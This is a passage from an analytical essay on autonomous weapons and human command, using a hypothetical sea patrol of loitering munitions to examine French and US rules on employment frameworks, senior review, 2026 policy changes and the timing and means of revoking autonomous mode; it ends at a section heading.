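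The lack of punishment seems the easiest of these differences to accept. Armies can hold the commander and the operator to account instead, within the limits of the legal doctrines that Spadaro and Miller discuss, and engineers can correct a fault in every munition at once, which a court martial cannot do for officers. Nobody can make up afterwards for a munition's lack of understanding, because an inquiry opens only after the frigate has sunk with its passengers.

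### Speed, numbers and lost communications

Some battles move too fast for armed forces to leave such decisions to lieutenants. The Committee points to missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 km per second. If a ship detects one 30 km away, the crew has about 18 seconds to identify it, decide and shoot. A captain who insists on approving each shot may lose the ship, and the crew's lives matter morally too.

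Large numbers of attackers create a similar problem. The Committee describes a swarm of small armed drones attacking a base from all sides. In *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, Lambert (2022), an associate researcher at de Boisboissel's centre, concludes that defending against very numerous, very fast, networked attackers far exceeds what people can perceive and think through. De Boisboissel reports a consensus among soldiers that a leader can handle at most seven sources of information at once, and fewer under fire. Napoleon put the number of units that one person can command at five, and according to the French army manual, the estimate has hardly changed.

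An enemy can also make a remotely operated weapon useless by jamming its communications link, while a weapon that selects its own targets can keep operating. The Prussian generals faced a similar problem when they could no longer direct distant units in time, and they responded by delegating. An advocate of autonomous weapons can fairly say that commanders who delegate to software are doing the same thing for the same reason.

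The case for letting the sea patrol attack by itself depends almost entirely on the data link being jammed or cut. With a working link, one person could probably approve every attack. Speed is a weak reason to delegate, since a frigate stays in the box long enough for a person to look at the sensor data. Twelve munitions are more than Napoleon's five or de Boisboissel's seven, but most of them will be searching empty water, and an operator need only consider the few that have found a match. But losing the link also stops the commander from taking the task back, so de Boisboissel's requirement would not be met.

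His argument fits a ship's gun that defends against missiles much better. Speed makes delegation necessary there, the crew stand next to the gun and can switch it off, and the situation has little time to change. He also accepts autonomous fire against saturation attacks and in areas closed to all people, on the same conditions as in naval combat.

### Reliability and trust

De Boisboissel expects that once an algorithm's success rate is indisputably higher than the best human operators', people will find it hard to deny that the algorithm does the job better. Machines also don't tire, panic or take revenge. Suppose, with invented figures, that in trials the munitions identify the right type of ship 99 times in 100, and experienced crews only 95 times. It would be odd to insist on the crews out of loyalty to human judgement, particularly if their extra mistakes led to attacks on neutral ships.

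The trials measure how often the munition finds what its commander ordered it to find. At ten past eleven in the example, it identifies the ship taking on passengers correctly, as an enemy frigate with the named radar. A munition with a perfect score would attack that ship every time. The commander wanted the lieutenant to be willing to stop when the order no longer served its purpose, and a better identification rate can't provide that.

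A weapon may also score worse against a real enemy. Schraagen quotes Lindsay, another contributor to the same book, who calls AI "an economic product of peace". AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgements about what the data mean, and war tends to destroy both. The Committee adds that machine-learning software works from statistical correlations that often mean nothing to people. Commanders may therefore know that a weapon has performed well without knowing why, which makes it hard to predict where it will stop performing well.

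The contrast between trust and reliability can be exaggerated. A colonel who receives a new lieutenant relies on a rank badge and a training record, which are certificates of a sort. Lieutenants misread orders, freeze and commit crimes, and according to the article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, mismatches between what a superior wants and what a subordinate does are first of all a problem among humans. The useful, narrower difference is that an officer who meets something that training didn't cover will often recognise it as strange, and can stop and ask. De Boisboissel would like designers to build some of this into machines, so that the software shuts the weapon down when it detects an unexpected and possibly dangerous situation. If engineers could make that work dependably, the munition would be much more like the lieutenant, and there would be much less need for recall. But the software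 would have to detect that the frigate's rescue was unexpected, even though every sensor reading it uses for targeting matches the order.

### Who may decide to delegate

In paragraph 116 of its opinion, the Committee says that subsidiarity still applies to partially autonomous weapons. It is referring to which level of human command decides how such a weapon may be used, for example whether the captain may launch the sea patrol or needs approval from fleet headquarters. The Committee observes that the technical complexity of these weapons leads higher levels to want more control, but it doesn't try to resolve the tension between this and subsidiarity. The command is to set the degree of control for each type of equipment and each context, as it does for existing weapons. The Committee also wants employment doctrine to document how combat and subsidiarity affect each other.

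The French army was already moving towards central control for other reasons. The 2010 manual warned that digital maps showing every unit would tempt generals to intervene at the lowest levels, and forbade them to do so. In a booklet on the army reform that began in 2023, the Ministère des Armées admits that the army has drifted from its tradition of intent and initiative. The ministry blames centralised decisions, a growing number of rules and an unfinished digital transition that has made procedures more complicated. The reform is meant to make subsidiarity central to command again.

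*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI could either centralise or decentralise command. A headquarters with a near-complete picture of the battle may start directing every platoon, while software on the front line could let small units act without waiting for instructions. The paper proposes that armies keep adjusting the degree of centralisation, with more central direction at the strategic level and more initiative at the tactical one. It also recommends abort criteria and a clear division of authority between people and machines. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper gives no test for how much central control a particular weapon needs, and most of its discussion concerns software that advises commanders. Ifri (2026), a French research institute on international affairs, finds a similar gap at sea. It argues that Western navies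 first need doctrine that establishes where autonomous systems have an advantage and what role they should have alongside crewed ships.

Delegating to machines may even reduce subsidiarity among people. In the missile boat, a lieutenant decided whether the frigate was worth attacking. If munitions replace the boat, part of that decision moves down into software and the rest moves up to whoever wrote the target description, quite possibly a staff officer at headquarters several days earlier. The lieutenant, now the operator, launches the munitions and watches. To preserve subsidiarity, a navy would have to let the captain and the operator shape the order, and train them well enough to know how the munitions will carry it out.

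## Orders set in advance: limits on target, place and time

Before a mission, a commander sets an employment framework, which contains limits on targets, area and time, along with any other constraints and rules of engagement (a force's instructions on when and how it may use its weapons). The target description in the sea patrol is part of this framework. Because a munition does not store the purpose of its mission, the framework must include anything the commander wants the munition to avoid, in a form its sensors can check.

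### The French rules

Four of the Defence Ethics Committee's guidelines, G6 to G9, cover frameworks. The most basic rule is that no partially autonomous weapon may go on a mission without a framework. So a commander can't launch the twelve munitions on their factory settings and use the manufacturer's target library in place of an order.

If events call for a new framework, the command must explicitly approve it, even in an emergency. That seems to rule out software that proposes a wider search area and goes ahead unless somebody objects within ten seconds. Waiting for approval makes little difference to the patrol. If a frigate leaves the box and the commander takes two minutes to approve a pursuit, the frigate travels 1.8 km, which a munition flying at 50 metres per second makes up in under a minute. But a crew with 18 seconds to stop an incoming missile can't wait for approval, so their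 commander has to foresee the attack and write a framework broad enough to cover it. The rule therefore gives commanders a reason to ask for broad frameworks, and a sufficiently broad one would restrict very little. The rule works only if somebody also checks how broad the frameworks are.

The Committee also forbids a machine from giving another machine a mission outside the framework. A munition that finds three frigates in the box may call in two more munitions, because the commander has already authorised those attacks, but it may not send one to search five kilometres outside the box. Without this rule, software could widen a mission in small steps through messages between machines, and an investigator would find no person who had ordered the result.

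Weapons may learn during a mission only under conditions that people have set beforehand. For the patrol, one sensible condition would let the munitions update their estimate of the wind but not the description of the target. If the software could also learn to recognize a warship's radar signal, its targeting could gradually depart from the commander's description even while it followed the rest of the order.

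### Hold, tight and free

Air defence commanders have long limited weapons in advance with a shorter order, which sets one of three weapons control statuses. Under *weapons hold*, crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

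The statuses differ mainly in what they mean for an unidentified aircraft. It is safe under tight but in danger under free, so the choice between them determines whether the aircraft or the defending force bears the risk when the aircraft's identity is uncertain. A commander can change a whole force's status with one word, without changing its other orders.

The statuses carry over to the sea patrol, with some adjustment. Under hold, the munitions would search and report but not attack, with no exception for self-defence. Free would endanger ferries and fishing boats, and would be defensible only in waters that everyone else had left. The patrol runs under tight, but "positively identified" is a weaker test for a munition than for a crew. An officer on a ship's bridge can combine the radar signal with the vessel's course, silhouette and answer to a radio call, and with the morning's intelligence,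 while the munition matches one signal against one stored description. The same order therefore lets the munition attack on much weaker evidence than a crew would have.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on autonomous systems, proposes a more deliberate kind of prior order in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She calls it an advance control directive and models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they lost the ability to decide. Some military operations move too fast for people to make decisions during them, and others are so slow that nobody could stay alert throughout. Devitt suggests that in both cases commanders could deliberate beforehand and authorise what the machine may do later, and that they would remain responsible because they had made the decision properly in advance.

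The analogy between a commander's advance orders and a patient's advance care directive supports the view that a decision can be a person's own even though it takes effect when that person can't intervene. Most people accept this of a patient who refused resuscitation in writing a year ago. Advance orders also share the best-known weakness of care directives, which is that people are poor at imagining the situation they are writing for. Hospitals cope because a doctor reads the document, notices when the case doesn't fit and asks the family, but nobody does this for a munition out of contact. Commanders also mostly put other people's lives at risk rather than their own, which is a reason to demand more foresight from them than from patients.

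Still, a directive in Devitt's sense would improve on a bare list of limits because it would record who deliberated, what they knew and which situations they considered. An inquiry could later tell whether an event was a surprise or something they had neglected to consider.

### The patrol's framework, written out

Here is what the commander of the sea patrol might sign before the launch at ten o'clock.

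| Element | Order |
|---|---|
| Authority | The commander approves this launch only. A named operator activates the munitions and watches them. |
| Targets | Enemy warships that emit the named radar signal |
| Area | The 20 km by 20 km box. Final attack runs only against ships at least 1 km inside its edge. |
| Time | 10:00 to 12:00. No final run begins after 11:59. |
| Constraints | No more than two munitions against one ship |
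| Rules of engagement | Weapons tight. The named signal counts as positive identification. |
| Messages between munitions | They may share sightings and call one another to attack inside the box. They may not change any line of this order. |
| Learning | The software may update its estimate of the wind. The target description stays frozen. |
| End | At noon, each remaining munition disarms itself and drops into the sea. |

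The odd figures for area and time allow for the last 2 km of the attack. A munition covers that distance in 40 seconds if the ship is stationary. If the ship is sailing directly away at 15 metres per second, the munition gains only 35 metres on it each second, so the run takes 57 seconds and the ship travels about 860 metres. Without a margin, a munition could start its run within the limits and hit its target outside the box or after noon. The 1 km margin reduces the area in which munitions may start an attack by almost a fifth, from 400 to 324 square kilometres, and some commanders would object to that.

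The line about rules of engagement is the weakest. The order covers "enemy warships", but the munition can test only for the signal, not for whether a ship is an enemy or a warship. Whether an attack stays within the order therefore depends on how reliably the signal identifies enemy warships.

### A hospital ship and a surrender

Suppose a hospital ship enters the box at half past ten. The enemy navy converted it from a supply vessel and kept the old radar, which emits the named signal, so the munition detects a match and attacks. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids attacks on such a ship. Its hull must be white with dark red crosses, and its government must notify the other side of its name and description at least ten days before using it, including its length and the number of its masts and funnels. The drafters were thinking of a lookout with binoculars, who could recognize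 the ship from these details.

Because the notification comes ten days early, the commander can address this in the framework, most simply by choosing a better signal. A hospital ship has no reason to carry a fire-control radar, which guides guns and missiles onto a target, whereas many kinds of vessel use the same navigation radar. The commander could also forbid attacks on any ship whose transponder broadcasts the identity of a listed hospital ship. An enemy frigate could then escape attack by broadcasting a false identity, though this would be a serious breach of the law of war. The commander therefore has to decide whether to accept losing some genuine targets. That loss is probably acceptable when the alternative is sinking a ship full of wounded people.

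Hospital ships can lose their protection if they take part in the fighting, but generally only after the other side has warned them and given them time to stop. The patrol's munitions can't issue a warning, so their framework should exclude every listed hospital ship and leave people to decide what to do about one that may have lost its protection.

A surrender is harder to handle with limits set in advance. At eleven, the captain of an enemy frigate in the box stops the engines, hauls down the flag and orders the crew to the boats. The law of war protects a ship that has clearly surrendered, but the frigate's radar is still turning, so nothing the munition measures has changed and the frigate remains a valid target under every line of the table.

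A commander who lists exempt ships in advance cannot include one that surrenders later. The commander could add a rule exempting any ship that stops transmitting. The crew could then save themselves by switching off their radar, if they knew it was attracting the munitions. But switching off is also the standard defence against weapons that home on radar, and for decades designers have made such weapons store the location of the signal's source so that they can still attack after the signal stops. A navy that wanted to give enemy crews a reliable way to surrender to its munitions would have to give up some of that capability and tell the enemy how to signal surrender.

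A camera trained to recognise white flags and lifeboats would help on a clear day. The frigate's captain could also radio the other fleet, and the operator could call off the munitions if the link were working. The framework can handle protected categories known in advance fairly well, but it is much worse at handling acts that change a ship's status during the mission. Either somebody has to be able to intervene when such acts occur, or the commander has to keep the mission so short and the area so empty that they are unlikely.

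### The American directive

The United States regulates these matters through Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon.

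The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. That is a fair reason not to require the same number of human approvals for a ship's gun and a loitering munition. But the vagueness also makes the rule very hard to break, because a commander accused of exercising too little judgement can reply that the amount was appropriate in the circumstances.

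The directive is more exact about advance limits. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get new input from the operator before continuing. In the patrol, a munition still chasing a frigate as it nears the edge of the box would have to break off or get that input. This American requirement is close to the French idea of a framework, but it mostly concerns the machine's design, while the French guidelines concern the command's approval of each framework.

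The requirement to stop or ask helps only if the weapon can detect when it has reached a limit. It doesn't protect the frigate that has surrendered, because the munition is still inside the box, it is before noon, and the signal matches. Under the directive's definitions, sinking that ship could well count as an "unintended engagement", a use of force against something that commanders didn't intend to attack. The Pentagon requires designers to reduce the probability of such events to acceptable levels, but says this doesn't mean minimizing the risk by never attacking anything.

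Learning during a mission would be difficult to fit into the American rules. After a weapon's initial trials, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require additional tests for each new or revised operating state. A munition that rewrote its own target description mid-mission could hardly go through them before its next attack. The directive does call for software that people can reprogram quickly, so that they can correct unintended behaviour when they discover it.

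### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, or being made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the intended time and area, that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check that training and controls have been shown to let people exercise the required judgement.

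The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects

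A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision falls under the second exemption. The sea patrol searches for ships to attack, so it is exempt only if it counts as semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary helps settle whether it does. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which has to be a distinct set of potential targets, such as one flotilla. A whole category doesn't qualify, even one as narrow as all tanks of the same model. "Any warship with this radar" is also a category, so the patrol is autonomous and needs both approvals.

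The uncertainty is greater when a group changes after the operator has selected it. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A person selected the formation, but the drones would now have to decide which tanks in the area had belonged to it. The launch order would then be much like the patrol's, although no one had signed a framework for a search.

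Approval covers a particular use as well as a particular machine. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they had approved the munitions for the open sea, a regional commander who wanted to use them in a crowded strait would probably need a new review in Washington. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver leaves the rule about human judgment in force but relaxes scrutiny when people are in a hurry. The French rule on new frameworks, by contrast, deliberately keeps the approval requirement at such moments.

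Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military currently authorises no offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports to the contrary. But the directive permits such weapons once the officials have approved them. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon.

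### No general rule about the loop

The directive's 2023 text sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It does not require a human in the loop, though officials often describe it as if it did. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told the Washington news site NOTUS that the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Under the directive, only some autonomous weapons are supervised, and supervision mainly determines whether they can skip the senior review.

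The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon. That is true of the patrol and of almost any weapon, so "in the loop" in this sense no longer distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a change to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to disable or alter systems that the armed forces depend on.

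The memorandum defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective. Because the definition specifies individuals, software can't be a link in the chain. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action as needed. If a revised directive applied that definition strictly to weapons in flight, a patrol that nobody could contact would fail it. Under a looser reading, correcting the software after the mission would be enough. The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so the drafters of a revision could cite it in support of either reading.

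In its introduction to an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations says the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he wasn't especially worried about a revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the revision would consider. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him.

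The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what any new version contains. Press coverage of its plans for autonomous weapons continued into December, apparently without mentioning a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for drone warfare, which Hegseth wants to begin operating by October 2027, but doesn't mention a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that no revision exists, since the Pentagon can change its policies without announcing it.

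In April the Pentagon had approved the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, which covers AI-initiated action, but the text became public only in late June. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine's chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't supply them. The chapter suggests that at least some planners expect future frameworks to leave more decisions to machines, which makes the missing text of the revised directive more important.

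### Congress and human authority

Members of Congress tried to put limits into law, which a defence secretary can't rewrite. Several senators, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in early summer 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included rules in its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the wording to a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and also finds substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

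The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It makes these phrases somewhat more specific by requiring that a system allow human operators to supervise it, include a way to intervene or end its operation, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and give its controllers adequate data. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, bar autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and impose duties on records and incidents.

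The requirements for supervision and intervention go beyond the 2023 directive, which lets officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. The sea patrol would need at least a receiver for a stop signal. Robert Work opposes blanket rules of this kind and would presumably object. But the draft doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

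O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the presidential memorandum by stopping the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain. That seems too strong, at least if "in the kill chain" means taking part in each attack. A commander who approved the table above and an operator who could recall the munitions would probably satisfy the wording that the Arms Control Association describes. More importantly, the amendment would stop the Pentagon from revising its own directive to abandon the 2023 standards.

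The committee adopted the amendment and sent the whole bill to the Senate in June by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and because he thought the administration had defied Congress by going to war with Iran. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that the final version was still unsettled in early October, and it is unclear whether the provisions on human authority have become law. If they haven't, their supporters will soon be better placed to try again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January 2027.

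## Revoking autonomous mode at any time

When a ceasefire begins or a frigate surrenders, somebody has to be able to stop munitions that are still carrying out their commander's orders. De Boisboissel wants leaders to be able to revoke the autonomous mode they authorised by taking the robot out of it. Treaty drafts and military documents also use the terms "abort", "deactivate", "disengage" and "terminate", often interchangeably, but these actions leave a weapon in very different states.

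### Revocation and its neighbours

When the operator revokes autonomous mode, a munition loses permission to select and attack targets on its own. It keeps flying and searching, but attacks only when a person orders it to attack a particular ship. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, in roughly the same position as an air defence crew at weapons hold. The commander can authorise autonomous mode again later.

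Aborting one attack does much less than revoking autonomous mode. Suppose a munition begins its final run on a vessel that the operator recognises as a trawler with a second-hand naval radar. The operator aborts, and the munition pulls up and goes back to searching. The trawler is still emitting the named signal, so a minute later the munition may find it again and dive. To protect the trawler, the operator also has to exclude it from the target list or revoke the mode.

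A pause suspends attacks temporarily, and its value depends on how it ends. If the munitions resume only on the operator's order, a pause is almost the same as revocation. But if they resume automatically after ten minutes, attacks can restart before a commander who needs eleven minutes to reach headquarters has got through.

An order to return doesn't necessarily stop a munition from attacking on the way. A munition recalled from the far side of the box takes nearly seven minutes to fly the 20 km back across it, and could attack a ship during that time unless its software also treats the recall as revoking autonomous mode. Many loitering munitions can't land, so their operators can't bring them back.

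Neither disabling a munition nor making it self-destruct can be reversed by radio. Disabling it disarms the warhead and stops the motor, so the munition falls into the sea. Self-destruction blows it up, which leaves less for the enemy to study and no intact warhead on the seabed, though the fragments may hit whatever is underneath.

| Act | State of the munition afterwards | Can it attack again? |
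|---|---|---|
| Abort of one attack | Searching, autonomous mode on | Yes, by itself, perhaps the same ship |
| Pause | Flying, autonomous mode suspended | Yes, once the pause ends |
| Revocation | Searching and reporting, autonomous mode off | Only if a person orders it |
| Return | Flying to a recovery point, mode on or off | Yes, by itself, if the mode is still on |
| Disabling | Disarmed, in the sea | No |
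| Self-destruction | Destroyed | No |

People should be more willing to revoke autonomous mode than to use either of the two permanent acts, because revocation uses some fuel and may mean missing a target, but it doesn't destroy the weapon. If the only stop button destroys the munition, an operator who doubts a target must destroy a weapon to investigate, and an operator who doubts the radar signal must destroy all twelve.

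Designers have to decide what revocation does to an attack already under way. If switching the mode off only prevents new target selections, a munition that has already selected a frigate 500 metres away will still hit it ten seconds later. For a ceasefire, the revocation command also has to abort every attack in progress.

### The means of stopping

The Defence Ethics Committee lists several ways for people to take control of a weapon: constant communication between the weapon and the command, tracking of its position, a device that interrupts its manoeuvre or sends it back to base, and self-destruction if it loses contact. The Committee also lists organisational methods, such as confirming an order by two different means.

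Revoking autonomous mode depends most on communication. A munition needs only a receiver to be called off after a ceasefire, but it usually has to transmit as well for the operator to notice that it is diving on the wrong ship. Because transmitting can reveal a weapon's position to the enemy and receiving generally doesn't, a navy could be tempted to build munitions that only receive. The operator could call these off based on information from other sources, but would rarely learn of the munitions' mistakes in time.

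Tracking lets the operator identify which of the twelve munitions to stop, and it helps people find munitions after the mission. The Committee notes in a footnote that armed forces are still searching for the mines and shells of the early 20th century, which nobody tracked. A munition that an operator disables over water poses a similar problem unless somebody records where it fell.

Confirming an order by two means protects against forgery. A forged stop signal would neutralise the whole patrol with a single radio message, and a forged order to resume could be worse. But confirmation takes time, which is scarce during a final run. For the patrol, a sensible compromise would be to require two means for starting or resuming autonomous mode and only one for stopping it. An enemy could then halt the munitions more easily, but a halted search does less harm than a wrongly sunk ship. The same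 compromise would suit a ship's missile defences badly, because a false stop signal there could kill the crew.

The Committee doesn't require a stop device for every weapon. It calls such a device "of major importance" but treats it as one possible safeguard among several, and in guideline G17 it asks for emergency deactivation systems only "if necessary". Under guideline G5, only the chain of command may change targets or cancel a mission in progress, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be able to. A French admiral could argue from this text that a ten-minute mission over empty water needs no stop device.

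De Boisboissel's own rules leave no such opening. In July 2015 more than 1,000 experts and researchers, among them Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, warned in an open letter against autonomous weapons and called for a ban. The following year, de Boisboissel, in *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, proposed six rules instead:

1. Trained military decision-makers activate the "autonomous shooting mode".
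2. The same decision-makers can always deactivate it, over direct links with back-ups.
3. They activate it only for a limited time and in a limited space.
4. The system records every activation.
5. They use it only against massed threats too fast for human reactions, in hostile environments, or where people have restricted access.
6. Self-learning software plays no part in detecting, acquiring or distinguishing targets.

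He thinks the second rule requires constant communication and that autonomous mode should switch itself off if the weapon detects a fault in its transmitter or receiver.

This rule is in some tension with the fifth. When a threat is too fast for people to handle, they will usually also be too slow to stop the weapon's response. Suppose a ship's gun in autonomous mode misclassifies a friendly helicopter as a missile. The crew will probably reach the switch too late for that helicopter, though perhaps in time for the next one. In such cases, people control the mode under the second rule but have very little control over any single attack. Control over the mode is still useful when a raid lasts several minutes.

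The conflict is harder to resolve in places that people can't easily reach. De Boisboissel names undersea and underground spaces among the areas suitable for these weapons, but ordinary radio waves barely penetrate seawater or rock. A torpedo that searches for submarines by itself might need a wire or an acoustic link, and neither works at every distance. Taken strictly, his second rule would exclude many of the undersea weapons he seems to allow.

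### Two weapons that operators can call off

Armed forces already use weapons that an operator can call off in flight. The operator of the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition, watches video from its camera and chooses the target. AeroVironment, its manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator abandon an attack after arming the munition, have it circle, and choose again. In the terms used above, this is an abort. There is no autonomous mode to revoke, because a person selects each target.

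The Block IV Tomahawk, a much larger cruise missile, has a two-way satellite link. According to the US Navy, controllers can use the link to send the missile a new aim point or mission in flight. They can divert the missile but not stop it, because it can't hover and its fuel is limited. Controllers who want to spare the original target therefore need somewhere harmless for the missile to come down.

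The two weapons show that engineers can put a working recall link both in a weapon that fits in a backpack and in one that flies at about 880 km/h. A maker of autonomous munitions who leaves it out is choosing to, for reasons of cost, vulnerability or secrecy. But people choose the targets of both weapons, so neither shows that an operator could supervise twelve munitions that choose their own.

### The timing condition

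A stop signal is useful only if it takes effect before the weapon hits. That gives a simple condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to respond < time left before impact

In the sea patrol, a munition starts its final run 2 km from the ship and reports this. At 50 metres per second, it will hit in 40 seconds. Suppose the operator takes 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 15 to decide, the signal takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the munition takes 1 second to turn away. These invented figures add up to 28 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds, or 600 metres, to spare.

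Now suppose the navy buys a faster munition that flies at 200 metres per second. It covers the same 2 km in 10 seconds, so it hits the ship just as the operator notices the problem. The operator can't revoke autonomous mode in time, even though the link and the stop button both work.

If the ship is also sailing straight at the slower munition at 15 metres per second, the two close at 65 metres per second and meet after about 31 seconds, which cuts the margin from 12 seconds to less than 3. A second confirmation of the order would use up that margin, as would having the munition check its receiver only every 30 seconds to save battery power.

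For any weapon that flies towards a target, then, "at any time" can only mean "until a known last moment". With the figures above and a stationary ship, someone must start to notice a mistake at least 28 seconds before impact, when the slow munition is 1.4 km away. The fast one is 5.6 km away at that point, so to leave time for revocation it would have to begin its final run from farther out than that, instead of from 2 km. But its sensors would then have to identify the ship from nearly three times as far away, and the ship's defences would have longer to shoot it down.

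The last moment at which a munition can be stopped also depends on why the commander wants to stop it. When the operator receives a ceasefire order, nobody needs to spot an error or weigh it up. Transmission and response take 3 seconds in all, during which the slow munition flies 150 metres and the fast one 600, so both can still be stopped for most of their final run. A fast munition can therefore remain under political control even if nobody could stop it in time after noticing that it had mistaken a trawler for a frigate. The ceasefire was the stronger argument for keeping a power to stop, and it is also the easier case technically.

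The ability to abort an attack helps only if the people involved know how late an abort can still work. If nobody has measured this, an operator may press the button too late and believe the attack is off, or give up when there is still time. The commander could state in the employment framework the distance at which an abort stops being reliable for each type of munition. Even then, a real operator may not notice the problem in 10 seconds and decide in 15, particularly with several munitions diving at once.

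### Weapons nobody can call back

Armies have always used weapons they couldn't recall. A howitzer shell fired at a target 20 km away is in the air for about a minute. With a fire-and-forget missile such as the American Javelin, a soldier locks the seeker onto one tank, launches and takes cover while the missile steers itself. A sea mine may wait months. An opponent of de Boisboissel's second rule can reasonably ask why autonomous weapons should have to meet a standard these weapons fail.

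Little changes between the last human judgement and the explosion of a shell or missile. A family may still walk into the target area while a shell is in the air, but the time in which a recall could save them is short, so a receiver in each shell would rarely prevent such deaths.

Mines are a much better precedent for the patrol, because the person who lays one doesn't know which ship will set it off or when. States have restricted this by treaty. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires most anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. As a back-up, nearly all must stop working within 120 days, for example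 because a battery runs flat. Most states later gave up anti-personnel mines.

So the law has long required weapons that nobody can recall to disarm themselves after a set time. By this precedent, a patrol without receivers could be acceptable if its munitions disarmed themselves soon enough, and the framework already requires them to do so at noon. They would also be far more selective than a drifting mine, which explodes against any hull. But a time limit only restricts how long a mistake can continue, and it would not protect a ship attacked by mistake at half past eleven. The 1907 treaty gave mines that drift with the current an hour to become harmless. The patrol lasts twice as long, and its munitions can travel 360 km in that time.

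The comparison supports a narrower rule than de Boisboissel's. Autonomous mode need not be revocable if a person has chosen the weapon's particular target and the attack follows within a minute or so. An undersea weapon that hunts for a class of targets and can't receive a stop signal would need to search a much smaller area than the patrol's, or search for a much shorter time.

### What the existing rules require

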